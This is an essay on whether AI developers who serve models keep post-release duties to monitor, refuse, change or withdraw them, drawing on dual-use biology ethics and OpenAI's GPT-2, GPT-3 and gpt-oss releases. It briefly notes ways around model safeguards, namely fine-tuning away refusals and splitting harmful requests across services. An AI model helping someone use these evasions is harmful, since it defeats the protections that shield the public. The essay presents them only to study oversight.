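# Continuing custody: do AI developers have a duty to monitor, intervene and recall after release?

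## Publish or withhold, and what changes when the developer keeps the model

A company that has trained an AI model can release it in two ways. It can release an open-weight model by posting the parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download, run and alter. Or it can offer a served model, keeping the parameters on its own computers or a hosting firm's and letting people use the model through an app or an API (an interface that other programs use to send it requests). Most people who have used a chatbot have used a served model.

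Whether a developer releases a model's weights or serves the model itself, strangers can use the model, and some will use it to hurt others. The developer can do little about this after an open-weight release, but if it serves the model, it can monitor use, refuse some users, change the model or withdraw it. The ethical question is whether these powers create duties. If a company could find out that someone is using its model to plan a crime, must it look? If it does find out, must it act, and must it tell anyone?

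The closest existing work on these questions is the ethics of dual-use research, which is research that can be used for both good and serious harm. Nuclear physicists worried about this before the Second World War. Most of the literature dates from the period after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, when concern shifted to biology. It deals with people who make something useful in good faith that someone else then uses to do harm. AI developers are in the same position, but the main difference is that a developer who keeps the model can still intervene after release.

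### The dual-use dilemma

In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, the philosophers Miller and Selgelid (2007) described the problem in terms that *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a later article on synthetic biology, treats as typical of the debate. A well-meaning researcher does work that promises some good, usually for human health, but the same work could help somebody else to kill people. That person might steal the researcher's dangerous materials or use the results. Miller and Selgelid distinguish the original users of research, who use it as the researcher intended, from secondary users, who use it for some other purpose. The dilemma comes from what secondary users might do, so it arises even when nobody suspects the researcher of anything.

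One of their examples is an Australian project to end the country's mouse plagues by making mice infertile. The scientists accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and they published the result in 2001. People feared that someone might try the same thing with smallpox.

To weigh such a case, Miller and Selgelid start with a rough calculation. They multiply the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be, then compare the result with the good that the research is meant to do. They acknowledge that these quantities are hard to estimate. Biologists can judge whether an experiment might yield a dangerous virus, but it takes security experts to judge whether anyone would make a weapon of it, and public health experts to judge how many people would then fall ill. To decide well, the mousepox scientists and their editors needed to know how likely terrorists were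 to get hold of smallpox, but they could not find out because governments classify that information.

Miller and Selgelid think that freedom of inquiry is a human right but that the right to life can override it. They imagine a researcher who accidentally discovers an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They argue that it would be prudent to withhold the finding until a vaccine or treatment is widely available, and to tell only the scientists who could help develop one. Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox scientists, objected that it was too late for censorship because the literature already contained more than enough information for anyone who wanted to cause mass harm. Miller and Selgelid reply that the next finding may be worse and so still shouldn't be ignored, and that an obscure fact in old journals is less dangerous than the same fact with its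 uses explained.

They would rather avoid choosing between publishing and withholding where they can, for example by having a journal print a finding without the details needed to repeat the experiment and pass those details to scientists with security clearance who have to check the work. They admit that this will sometimes fail, because the idea alone can be enough for a skilled reader. Even when it works, the decision about what to release still comes before publication, and the shortened paper can no more be recalled afterwards than the full one could.

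Most of the debate was about this kind of decision. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defines the dual-use problem as one facing an agent who is "considering whether to pursue some project" likely to create or spread risky knowledge. Bezuidenhout and Rappert (2012), in *The Ethical Issues of Dual-Use and the Life Sciences*, observe that much of the discussion focused on a few key moments, such as deciding whether to fund an experiment or publish it. In 2003 a group of journal editors announced that they would sometimes ask for changes to papers or reject them on security grounds, and the 2011–12 dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu was also about what to publish. Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, trace this focus on publication to a few influential American reports, and add that the journals'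 extra security reviews had not yet led to any rejections.

On the publish-or-withhold framing, the main ethical choice about dangerous knowledge comes once, before release. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* argues that once dual-use experiments are in print, it is nearly impossible to control who gets the information. An author does not know who is reading and cannot stop them. If control is possible only before publication, it makes sense to concentrate on the ethical choice made then. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, objects to the related habit of asking mainly what researchers intended, because it overlooks the harms that arise later, as research circulates and other people repurpose it.

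### Duties to guard and to report

Dual-use ethics does address some of what happens after publication, though. Research can also produce viruses, which stay in the laboratory's freezers after the paper is published. Miller and Selgelid want mandatory rules for storing, moving and accessing dangerous samples, and they want the government held responsible for whether those rules are adequate. They discuss licences for laboratories that use risky techniques and security checks on the people who work in them. They also single out private industry, where research often escapes the kind of ethics committees that universities have and the pursuit of profit may make firms less reluctant to take on dangerous work.

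In *Taking due care*, Kuhlau, Eriksson and colleagues (2008) assessed which of six proposed obligations for life scientists were reasonable. They rejected two, preventing bioterrorism and taking part in the response to an attack, as beyond scientists' responsibility. They concluded that it is more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the possible harmful implications of their work, to protect access to sensitive material, technology and knowledge, and to report activities of concern. None of these duties is unconditional. But sensitive material needs protection for as long as it is stored, and a suspicious order or visitor may turn up years after the paper came out. Dual-use ethics therefore already included duties much like custody and monitoring, which the narrower publish-or-withhold framing leaves out.

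Kuhlau and colleagues sorted the proposals using five criteria of preventable harm, which Bezuidenhout (2011) summarises in *Data Sharing and Dual-Use Issues*. Under these criteria, responsibility depends on a person's social role or position, and on their professional capacity and ability to act. The harmful consequences should be reasonably foreseeable, the benefits of the research should outweigh its risks, and there should be no other reasonable way to achieve the results.

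The criterion of capacity and ability depends most plainly on what the scientist can do. Foreseeability also depends on this indirectly, since what people can foresee depends on what they can find out. So does the last criterion, if it asks whether somebody else could prevent the harm more easily (Bezuidenhout's summary leaves that open). Role and the balance of benefit against risk do not. A scientist who has already published has little ability to prevent harm and is poorly placed to foresee it, so it is unsurprising that Kuhlau and colleagues ask little of individuals. They would not even require a researcher to estimate the likelihood or scale of misuse, because one researcher cannot do that alone. When Kuhlau defended a thesis on the subject, Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013) reported the same condition, that scientists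 have obligations but "need the ability to take this responsibility".

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, ties responsibility to control even more tightly, arguing that we are responsible only for what we can control. Ehni compares the scientist whose published work helps an attacker to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about, or explains where to find stones and mentions that one could throw them through windows. This is usually innocent, but it may be negligent if that person should have known that people nearby were looking for stones to throw. Even then, the negligence is slight because someone else does the throwing. The duties that follow, such as warning the authorities or not publishing, are what Kant called imperfect duties, which are binding but leave room for judgment about when and how to carry them out. Ehni also wants institutions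 to relieve individual scientists of as much of this responsibility as possible. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* likewise argues that scientists should share the responsibility, because they tend to misjudge the risks and benefits of their own work and other bodies can judge them better.

Miller and Selgelid discuss another case close to an AI company's situation, that of firms that build genes to order. They say the law should require these firms to report any request for the genome of an organism that could serve as a weapon of mass destruction. Such a firm sells the use of its equipment but keeps the equipment itself. It sees every order before filling it and can refuse.

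### Software as information and software as a tool

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how to release AI safely, also uses DNA-printing laboratories as an example. Shevlane points out that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and on the right computer it can write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can hand over the file, or keep it and let people use the tool in limited ways, much as a keycard lets the holder into certain rooms of a building.

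The distinction matters because partial disclosure works badly for this kind of information. A country can reveal how many warheads it has and keep their location secret, but know-how is harder to divide. Shevlane argues that no level of knowledge lets users do only good things with a technology: either they know too little to use it at all, or they know enough to use it as they please. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any replies from it unless they found substitute code online, and those who did got the offensive replies too.

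Developers also cannot take back information they have released. In Shevlane's words, "the donor of information cannot later change their mind", and recipients can pass it to people the donor would never have chosen. It is a bigger problem because developers often cannot tell in advance what harm a model will do. The potential harm may also change after release, as new technologies make an old model more dangerous or more people become inclined to misuse it.

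As an alternative, Shevlane proposes structured access, which lets people use a model without giving them the means to copy or alter it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, because a user who can retrain a model can also train away its safeguards. Developers can apply both to some extent to software that runs on the user's own machine, but Shevlane thinks this is much easier when the model stays on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's GPT-3 did.

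The obvious objection is that this gives a great deal of power to AI companies, which also have something to sell. Shevlane accepts this concern but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. Shevlane also questions whether giving models away spreads power as widely as people assume. Downloading a model lets a person use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it. And some technologies mainly help those who already have authority. If handcuffs became cheap and common, the police would still make the arrests. This is a fair reply to the claim that open release is automatically more democratic, but it does less to reassure anyone who distrusts the company that controls access today, before a government has set any rules.

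### Continuing custody

Continuing custody is the power a developer keeps over a released model that it runs itself. The word was already used in research ethics, where Bezuidenhout describes discussions of how to preserve a "chain of custody" over study participants' data once other scientists can reuse it. Custody of a served model consists of four powers, all of which Shevlane describes.

The developer can *see* how people use the model, because every request passes through computers that it runs or rents. Its staff can read a sample of the traffic, or use a classifier (a program that sorts text or activity into categories) to flag what looks like misuse. The developer can *refuse* service by declining a request, limiting how many requests a user may make, closing an account or barring a kind of use. It can *change* the model, the filters around it or the rules for using it, and users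 get the change without installing anything. It can also *withdraw* a capability, a version or the entire model.

Different makers hold these powers to very different degrees.

| What the maker has released or kept | See later use | Refuse a user | Change it | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | No | No | By a correction; old copies remain | By a retraction; old copies remain |
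| Stored virus sample | Yes, through records and inspections | Yes | Hardly applies | Yes, by destroying the stock |
| Open-weight model | No | Only before the download | By a new version; old copies remain | From the developer's own site; old copies remain |
| Served model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the answers already given |

By this measure, a served model is more like the virus in the freezer than the paper about it. But a laboratory gives only a few trained people access to its freezer, while an AI company may give millions of strangers access to its model.

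Custody also has gaps. The developer sees what a user types and what the model replies, but not what the user does next, and a student's question about poisons can look much like a murderer's. The developer cannot recall an answer the model has already given, just as it could not recall a printed article. Users can also collect a model's answers and train a copy on them, though Shevlane mentions quotas on requests as one defence.

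Each of the duties in dispute relies on one or more of these powers. A duty to monitor means looking for harmful use or behaviour after release, which requires the power to see. A duty to intervene means acting on what the developer finds, by refusing a request, closing an account or changing the model. A duty to warn means telling possible victims or the authorities about a danger, which requires only what the developer has seen and someone to contact. Recall means taking a released model or version out of use, whether the developer chooses to or the state orders it.

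### From ability to duty

Shevlane recommends structured access as a safer way to release a model. It is a further step to say that a developer with these controls is obliged to use them. The argument for taking that step is short:

1. People owe due care against harm that they can foreseeably prevent at reasonable cost.
2. A developer that serves a model keeps the power, after release, to prevent some of that harm.
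3. So the developer's duty of care does not end at release.

The opening premise is close to what Kuhlau and colleagues say about scientists, although theirs is stricter because they speak of harm that is foreseeable and "highly probable". For a service with millions of users, the difference may be smaller than it looks. Although any particular user is very unlikely to be planning an attack, somebody among them will almost certainly try to do serious harm, and the developer cannot foresee who. That is a reason to start with monitoring, which can turn a general expectation of misuse into knowledge of a particular case, giving the developer some foresight that someone who publishes a paper never has.

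The developer's power is only partial, because a refused user can try again under another name or download an open-weight model. Ramshaw's objection about the published literature therefore applies here in a new form, and so does the reply that other routes lower the value of closing this one without making it worthless. Refusal achieves little if an open-weight model would serve the user just as well, but it may achieve a lot if only the developer's own model is good enough.

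The conclusion is only that the duty continues, which leaves open how much it demands. A developer might satisfy it with a few automatic checks, or might need a large staff and a direct line to the police. The answer depends on what counts as "reasonable cost", a phrase too vague to settle the question in the abstract.

A developer could escape its continuing duties by posting the parameters online and giving up control, so the argument also seems to reward the wrong behaviour. But giving up control is itself a choice made before release, with foreseeable effects, and the older ethics of publishing and withholding applies to it in full. The developer therefore cannot excuse the resulting harm by pointing out that it no longer controls the model.

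The argument has three weak points. First, ability alone may not create a duty. A doctor on holiday could treat many sick strangers but does not owe treatment to all of them. Second, another person does the harm, and on Ehni's account whoever supplied the means therefore bears only a low degree of responsibility. Third, a company that reads conversations to catch a few wrongdoers intrudes on everyone else who uses the model, including people who tell it things they have told nobody else.

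## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011–12: published results and stored viruses

In September 2011, at a conference on Malta, the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that the H5N1 bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. People had caught H5N1 only from birds, but the fatality rate was high, at 59% according to *Dual-use decision making* (Evans, 2015). Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam had produced a version that passed between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

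The experiments produced papers that anyone could read once they were published, and viruses that the laboratories kept. The case therefore helps show which duties depend on still possessing what one has made.

### The fight over publication

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Both journals asked the NIH to review the manuscripts, and the NIH passed them to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall, two former members of the board, recall in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) that it had worked in relative obscurity until then and probably had no clear idea what a problematic paper would look like. The fear was that somebody with only basic skills in virology could use the details to make a virus capable of causing a deadly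 pandemic.

In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. It also wanted the authors to say more about the research's value for public health and the existing security oversight. According to *Improving Biosecurity* (2013), a report by the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), this was the first time anyone had advised against publishing a scientific article in full for security reasons.

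Many flu researchers were unhappy. Peter Palese, who had worked on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, argued that the more dangerous a pathogen is, the more important it is to study it and share the results. The researchers also pointed out that the infected ferrets had become only mildly ill and none had died of the infection. The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that the affair would undermine agreements under which countries share flu samples. Critics doubted that the findings would help much. According to Evans, they argued that a natural pandemic strain may not carry the same genetic changes as a laboratory one, so knowing about the laboratory changes may not help anyone detect it in advance.

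In January 2012 the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work, which they later extended to more than a year. In February experts at a WHO meeting supported full publication. In late March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 for publishing Fouchier's.

The board's reasons were that the revised papers did not seem to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse, and that new evidence suggested knowing about specific mutations might improve surveillance of wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits and had relied on an inadequate assessment of the threat.

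*Nature* then published Kawaoka's paper, but the Dutch government insisted on an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript under a European regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to KNAW, this astonished researchers, because the regulation exempts basic scientific research and no government had applied it to a life-science manuscript before. Erasmus Medical Centre applied under protest and got the licence at the end of April, and *Science* published the paper in June 2012. Erasmus kept contesting the requirement, but in September 2013 a district court sided with the government. The court read the exemption narrowly and also held that the work was not basic research, because it had the practical purpose of showing that the virus could spread through the air.

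The board and the licensing office could act only before publication. The main American export rules for pathogens and related technology exempt published information. Lawyers explained in a paper for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) that a researcher can therefore free even the most sensitive results from these controls by posting them on the internet, unless the government has classified the results or the grant restricts them.

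### Giving the details only to some readers

If the journals cut the papers, as the board originally advised, scientists working on vaccines or surveillance would still need the missing parts. The editor of *Science* said the journal would make the cuts only if the US government set out a written, transparent plan for supplying the missing information to every responsible scientist who requested it for legitimate public health work. Such a plan would have offered a middle option between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone. Miller and Selgelid had suggested something similar in 2007.

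It never happened, partly for legal reasons. Under a presidential directive from 1985, American scientists may publish all fundamental research unless the government classifies it. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that this left open publication or classification, "and nothing in between". Classification was unworkable because both groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies in 2016 that the journal had decided in 2012 not to cut key findings from papers or send them only to selected people. He also raised practical objections, asking who would hold the data, who would decide which scientists could see them and by what criteria, and how anything could stay confidential once it had reached a university or public health laboratory.

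Most of these questions have answers in principle. A government could appoint a keeper for the data and write the criteria. But nobody had done this by early 2012, and two journals could hardly do it while publication was on hold. Confidentiality is the harder problem. Everyone who receives the details can pass them on, so each additional approved reader makes a leak more likely.

In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a paper about a new botulinum toxin that seemed to resist every available antiserum. It published the paper without the toxin's genetic sequence and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote existed. Imperiale and Casadevall think this was responsible given the apparent threat, but they point out that other scientists could neither check the finding nor start work on a countermeasure. Later work showed that existing antisera did neutralise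 the toxin. A journal can therefore withhold information, at least for a while, but in this case doing so delayed the discovery that the alarm was exaggerated.

The H5N1 papers lacked a custodian to keep the details, check each applicant and continue doing both for years. A company that serves an AI model already has that role, so structured access can work for a model even though it could not for these papers.

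### The viruses in the freezer

Laboratories do have to act as custodians of the viruses themselves. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to public health or agriculture. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu. Anyone who makes, possesses, transfers or uses a select agent needs the government's authorisation (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

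The select agent regulations then follow the material for as long as it exists:

- **Access.** The laboratory may give access only to people whom the government has approved after a security check by the FBI.
- **Inventory.** It must keep a current inventory of what it has in long-term storage, and records of who has had access.
- **Transfer.** It may send a sample only to a recipient with the right to hold it, and normally needs approval beforehand.
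- **Loss.** If a sample goes missing, the laboratory must tell the authorities immediately, and it must report the loss even if the sample later turns up.

These duties of custody look a lot like the duties in dispute for AI developers. Keeping an inventory is a form of monitoring, the access rules require the laboratory to turn people away, and the rule on losses is a duty to warn. The laboratory owes these precautions because it has the virus, even without evidence that a particular person plans to steal it. It can end them by destroying its stock or handing it to another authorised laboratory.

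This helps with the worry that ability alone does not create a duty. The doctor on holiday can help sick strangers but did not make them sick. A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus and decides to keep it has created the hazard and benefits from having it. That is a much better reason to demand precautions than its ability to take them, and it also seems to apply to a company that trains a model and sells access to it.

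How much of this the law required varied by country. In 2012 the Dutch government told parliament that it had rules on biosafety, which deals with accidents, but almost no legal requirements on biosecurity, which deals with theft and deliberate misuse. Many institutions had their own security arrangements, and the Dutch academy had written a voluntary code of conduct in 2007. The government found a law that let it delay Fouchier's manuscript, even though it had few laws to prevent theft of the virus.

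Custody also fails sometimes. Investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an insider at a US government laboratory, whom locks would not have stopped. In 2014, after further papers of this kind and a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government paused some of these experiments until December 2017. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that the list itself may mislead. A determined person can find some listed organisms in nature, and a short list draws attention away from threats not on it, such as Zika, which few experts expected.

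### Companies that make DNA to order

Someone who has read a dangerous paper but has no access to the virus might try to order the virus's genes from a gene-synthesis company. Miller and Selgelid wanted the law to require such companies to report these requests. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, treat the step where a digital sequence becomes physical material as the main point at which to stop misuse.

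For a long time many companies hardly checked their orders. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* consulted scientists to minimise the hazard, then invented a company and had a short fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think the industry probably took the story as a warning that its reputation would suffer if somebody used its products to do harm. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their precautions and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders.

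The company screens both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a person investigates any worrying match. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (2026) finds that recent standards, including British guidance, largely agree on how to check customers. The company should verify every customer's identity and, if an order contains a sequence of concern, also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the sequence.

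Human analysis is expensive, because harmless orders often resemble dangerous ones and the price of DNA has been falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper system that would instead compare orders automatically with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which the companies would keep up to date. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the two companies dropped it within months. Epstein and colleagues note that a company deciding whether to report a customer must weigh warning signs against its customers' trust and the need to protect their intellectual property.

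On November 5, 2026 the White House made American rules on synthetic DNA much stricter, with a policy summarised in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

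It does not cover private buyers, though. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone, but a firm that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter asking for a legal requirement. The signatories include leaders of DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

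Britain has had detailed screening guidance since October 2024, but it is voluntary and has no comparable means of enforcement. The European Union may go furthest with its proposed Biotech Act, which would require every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the Union to screen orders, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Union to adopt it in 2027. As of December 2026, neither the two national governments nor the Union has a general law in force that requires every supplier to screen every order.

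Even the new American policy on synthetic DNA has gaps. The Chinese-language report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes several specialists who welcome the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a buyer could split purchases among several suppliers, none of which would see the full order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA.

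Gronvall's other concern is benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the new policy, a machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from some limited offline use, so a control stays on the machine after it is sold. According to Gronvall, this applies only to new machines, and many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back older machines or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. How much control remains after a sale therefore depends on what the manufacturer built into the machine beforehand.

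### What the dilemma framing leaves out

Describing H5N1 as a choice between publishing and withholding leaves out almost all of this machinery. Edwards, Revill and Bezuidenhout (2014) make roughly this complaint in *From Cases to Capacity*, arguing that the language of ethical dilemmas obscures how societies govern risky research.

Edwards and colleagues argue, in part, that scientists rarely experience a dilemma. Fouchier had followed the Dutch rules and showed no sign of being torn, telling a meeting at the Royal Society that the research "should have been done, and should have been published". The moratorium came after the board's advice and the political row, so they attribute it mostly to politics rather than collective doubt.

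A defender of the framing might reply that two obligations can conflict even if the person who has them is untroubled, and that seems right. Edwards and colleagues define a dilemma as a paralysing moment, which is a demanding definition. Fouchier's confidence is evidence only of his own view, and the board's 12–6 vote suggests that informed people could still find the choice hard.

Their other, stronger argument is that treating each worrying paper as a separate puzzle for a scientist or a local committee leaves out questions that no single scientist can answer, such as whether anyone should fund this line of research. One board member wanted to know how many laboratories should be doing such work at all. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, funders and universities have made most of the decisions that matter. Evans adds that a paper's benefits also depend on other institutions. A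 finding about flu cannot lead to better protection if manufacturers can't produce enough vaccine or nobody delivers it to the countries that need it.

American policy has since moved in this direction. In 2012 and 2013 the government made funders and research institutions explicitly responsible for overseeing risky work, and began reviewing certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying a new policy will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk research.

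Still, Edwards and colleagues grant that the framing is useful for teaching scientists that misuse is possible. It also draws attention to publication, the one step in the H5N1 affair that nobody could reverse. The researchers could stop and restart their experiments, and a laboratory could tighten its security or destroy a virus. But it is a mistake to assume that publication was the only decision.

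In the H5N1 case, the continuing duties applied to what people still held. Laboratories had to guard their viruses, and the researchers could pause their next experiments because they still controlled them. The rules on access and inventory did not require Fouchier or Kawaoka to track their readers, which neither could have done. But control did not automatically create legal duties. DNA companies could inspect every order years before any government required them to.

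## Three OpenAI releases: GPT-2, GPT-3 and gpt-oss

OpenAI has released language models in different ways. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its servers and let approved customers use it. In August 2025 it posted the weights of two models called gpt-oss for anyone to download. The models differ greatly in ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the release method. But OpenAI worried about misuse each time, and how much it could do about it afterwards depended on how it had released the model.

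### GPT-2: one size at a time

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a user's opening with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, though it often took a few tries. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. It noted that biologists and security researchers had long debated what to publish, and admitted that it wasn't sure its decision was right.

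In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, in which a developer releases a family of models gradually and studies the effects of each stage before the next. It released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The full model followed on November 5 (Synced, 2019).

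Between stages, OpenAI did its own research and gave four academic partners access to the larger models, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had selected some of the samples. OpenAI said in August that results like this made it more cautious. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model.

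Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen material) to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models, so withholding the full model was achieving less and less.

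OpenAI also looked for misuse by watching websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but nobody with both the skill and a plan. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method would probably miss criminal gangs and governments, which don't discuss their plans in public. They also accept that if OpenAI found misuse, it would have to alert the people affected. So OpenAI took on a weak form of the duties to monitor and warn for a model it no longer controlled.

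But OpenAI had almost no power to intervene. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans for the full model. Changing those plans was its only real way to intervene, much as Fouchier and Kawaoka could pause their next experiments but not recall their papers. Staged release lets a developer learn from a small mistake before making a larger one, but it doesn't let the developer take back a model that is already out.

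According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers called OpenAI's caution smart and others called it a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had given the full model to a few journalists, who wrote alarming headlines, while members of the public couldn't check the model themselves.

### GPT-3: approved customers and approved uses

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened API access to models from the GPT-3 family. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, few organisations could run models that large, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. The company said it could not predict how people would use the models, so it preferred to start with a few users and broaden access over time.

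At first only invited customers could use the API, and any application built on it had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI asked what the application did, who would use it, how risky it was and how the builder planned to deal with misuse. It worried most about open-ended applications that let people generate whatever text they liked in large amounts. Builders could reduce the risk by, for example, having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or restricting who could use the application.

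OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam. It said it would also cut off applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users, so a business could lose access before anyone was harmed.

There is some evidence that these powers mattered. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using its later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if it had released the weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. That seems right about detection, but it is harder to know how much the disruption hindered the hackers, since they could look for other tools.

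Keeping control of GPT-3 also made independent research harder. Anyone who wanted to study the model needed permission from OpenAI, even though their findings might be critical of it. Tens of thousands of people applied to the company's programme for academic researchers, which began with very few places.

Custody also depends on security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

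### gpt-oss: back to open weights

OpenAI released no more open-weight language models until August 5, 2025, when it published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have. Both came with a licence that lets people modify them and use them commercially.

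Competition was part of the reason. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Fortune (2025) also quotes Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks, who thought an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or the API. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI stressed that businesses and governments could run the models on their own infrastructure, and smaller organisations and poorer countries could afford them.

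In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that once the models were released, determined attackers could train away their refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

### Who can see and stop what

The table shows which powers OpenAI kept over each model. In the last two rows, custody is divided, and the details depend on the contract.

| Model and how people get it | See later use | Refuse a user | Change it | Withdraw it |
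|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, after download | Only what people reveal in public | No | By a new version; old copies remain | From OpenAI's own site; old copies remain |
| GPT-3, through the API | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss, after download | Only what people reveal in public | No | By a new version; old copies remain | From OpenAI's own site; old copies remain |
| Closed model run by a cloud company | Only what the host passes on | Through the host | By supplying the host with a new version | If the contract allows it |
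| Served model, for a business whose data the developer does not store | While a request is being processed, but not later | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This divides information. For example, a school might buy a homework app whose maker pays a cloud company to run a model trained by someone else. A pupil might then ask the app how to make a bomb.

Only the pupil knows why they asked the question. The app's maker has the pupil's account and perhaps a history of earlier questions. The cloud company processes the request but may know only which business sent it. The developer knows the most about the model, including what its tests found and which tricks get past its safeguards, but it may never learn that anyone asked. The app's maker is therefore best placed to judge the pupil, while a different company, the developer, is best placed to judge the model.

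Someone who wants harmful help from AI can break the task into harmless-looking questions and send them to different services, just as a buyer can split a DNA order among several suppliers.

If the developer serves the model itself but stores no data, it can still check a request automatically and refuse it. But it can't connect today's question with one from last month or go back through old conversations after a crime. Businesses often have good reasons to want no data stored, such as protecting patients or trade secrets. Most of the responsibility for noticing a pattern then falls on the business, which may have no staff to look for one.

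OpenAI couldn't know every end user of GPT-3, so when it reviewed applications built on the model, it asked the builders who their users were and made them responsible for some of the safeguards. With gpt-oss it could only advise, and it told businesses that they might have to add their own protections to match those around the models it hosts.

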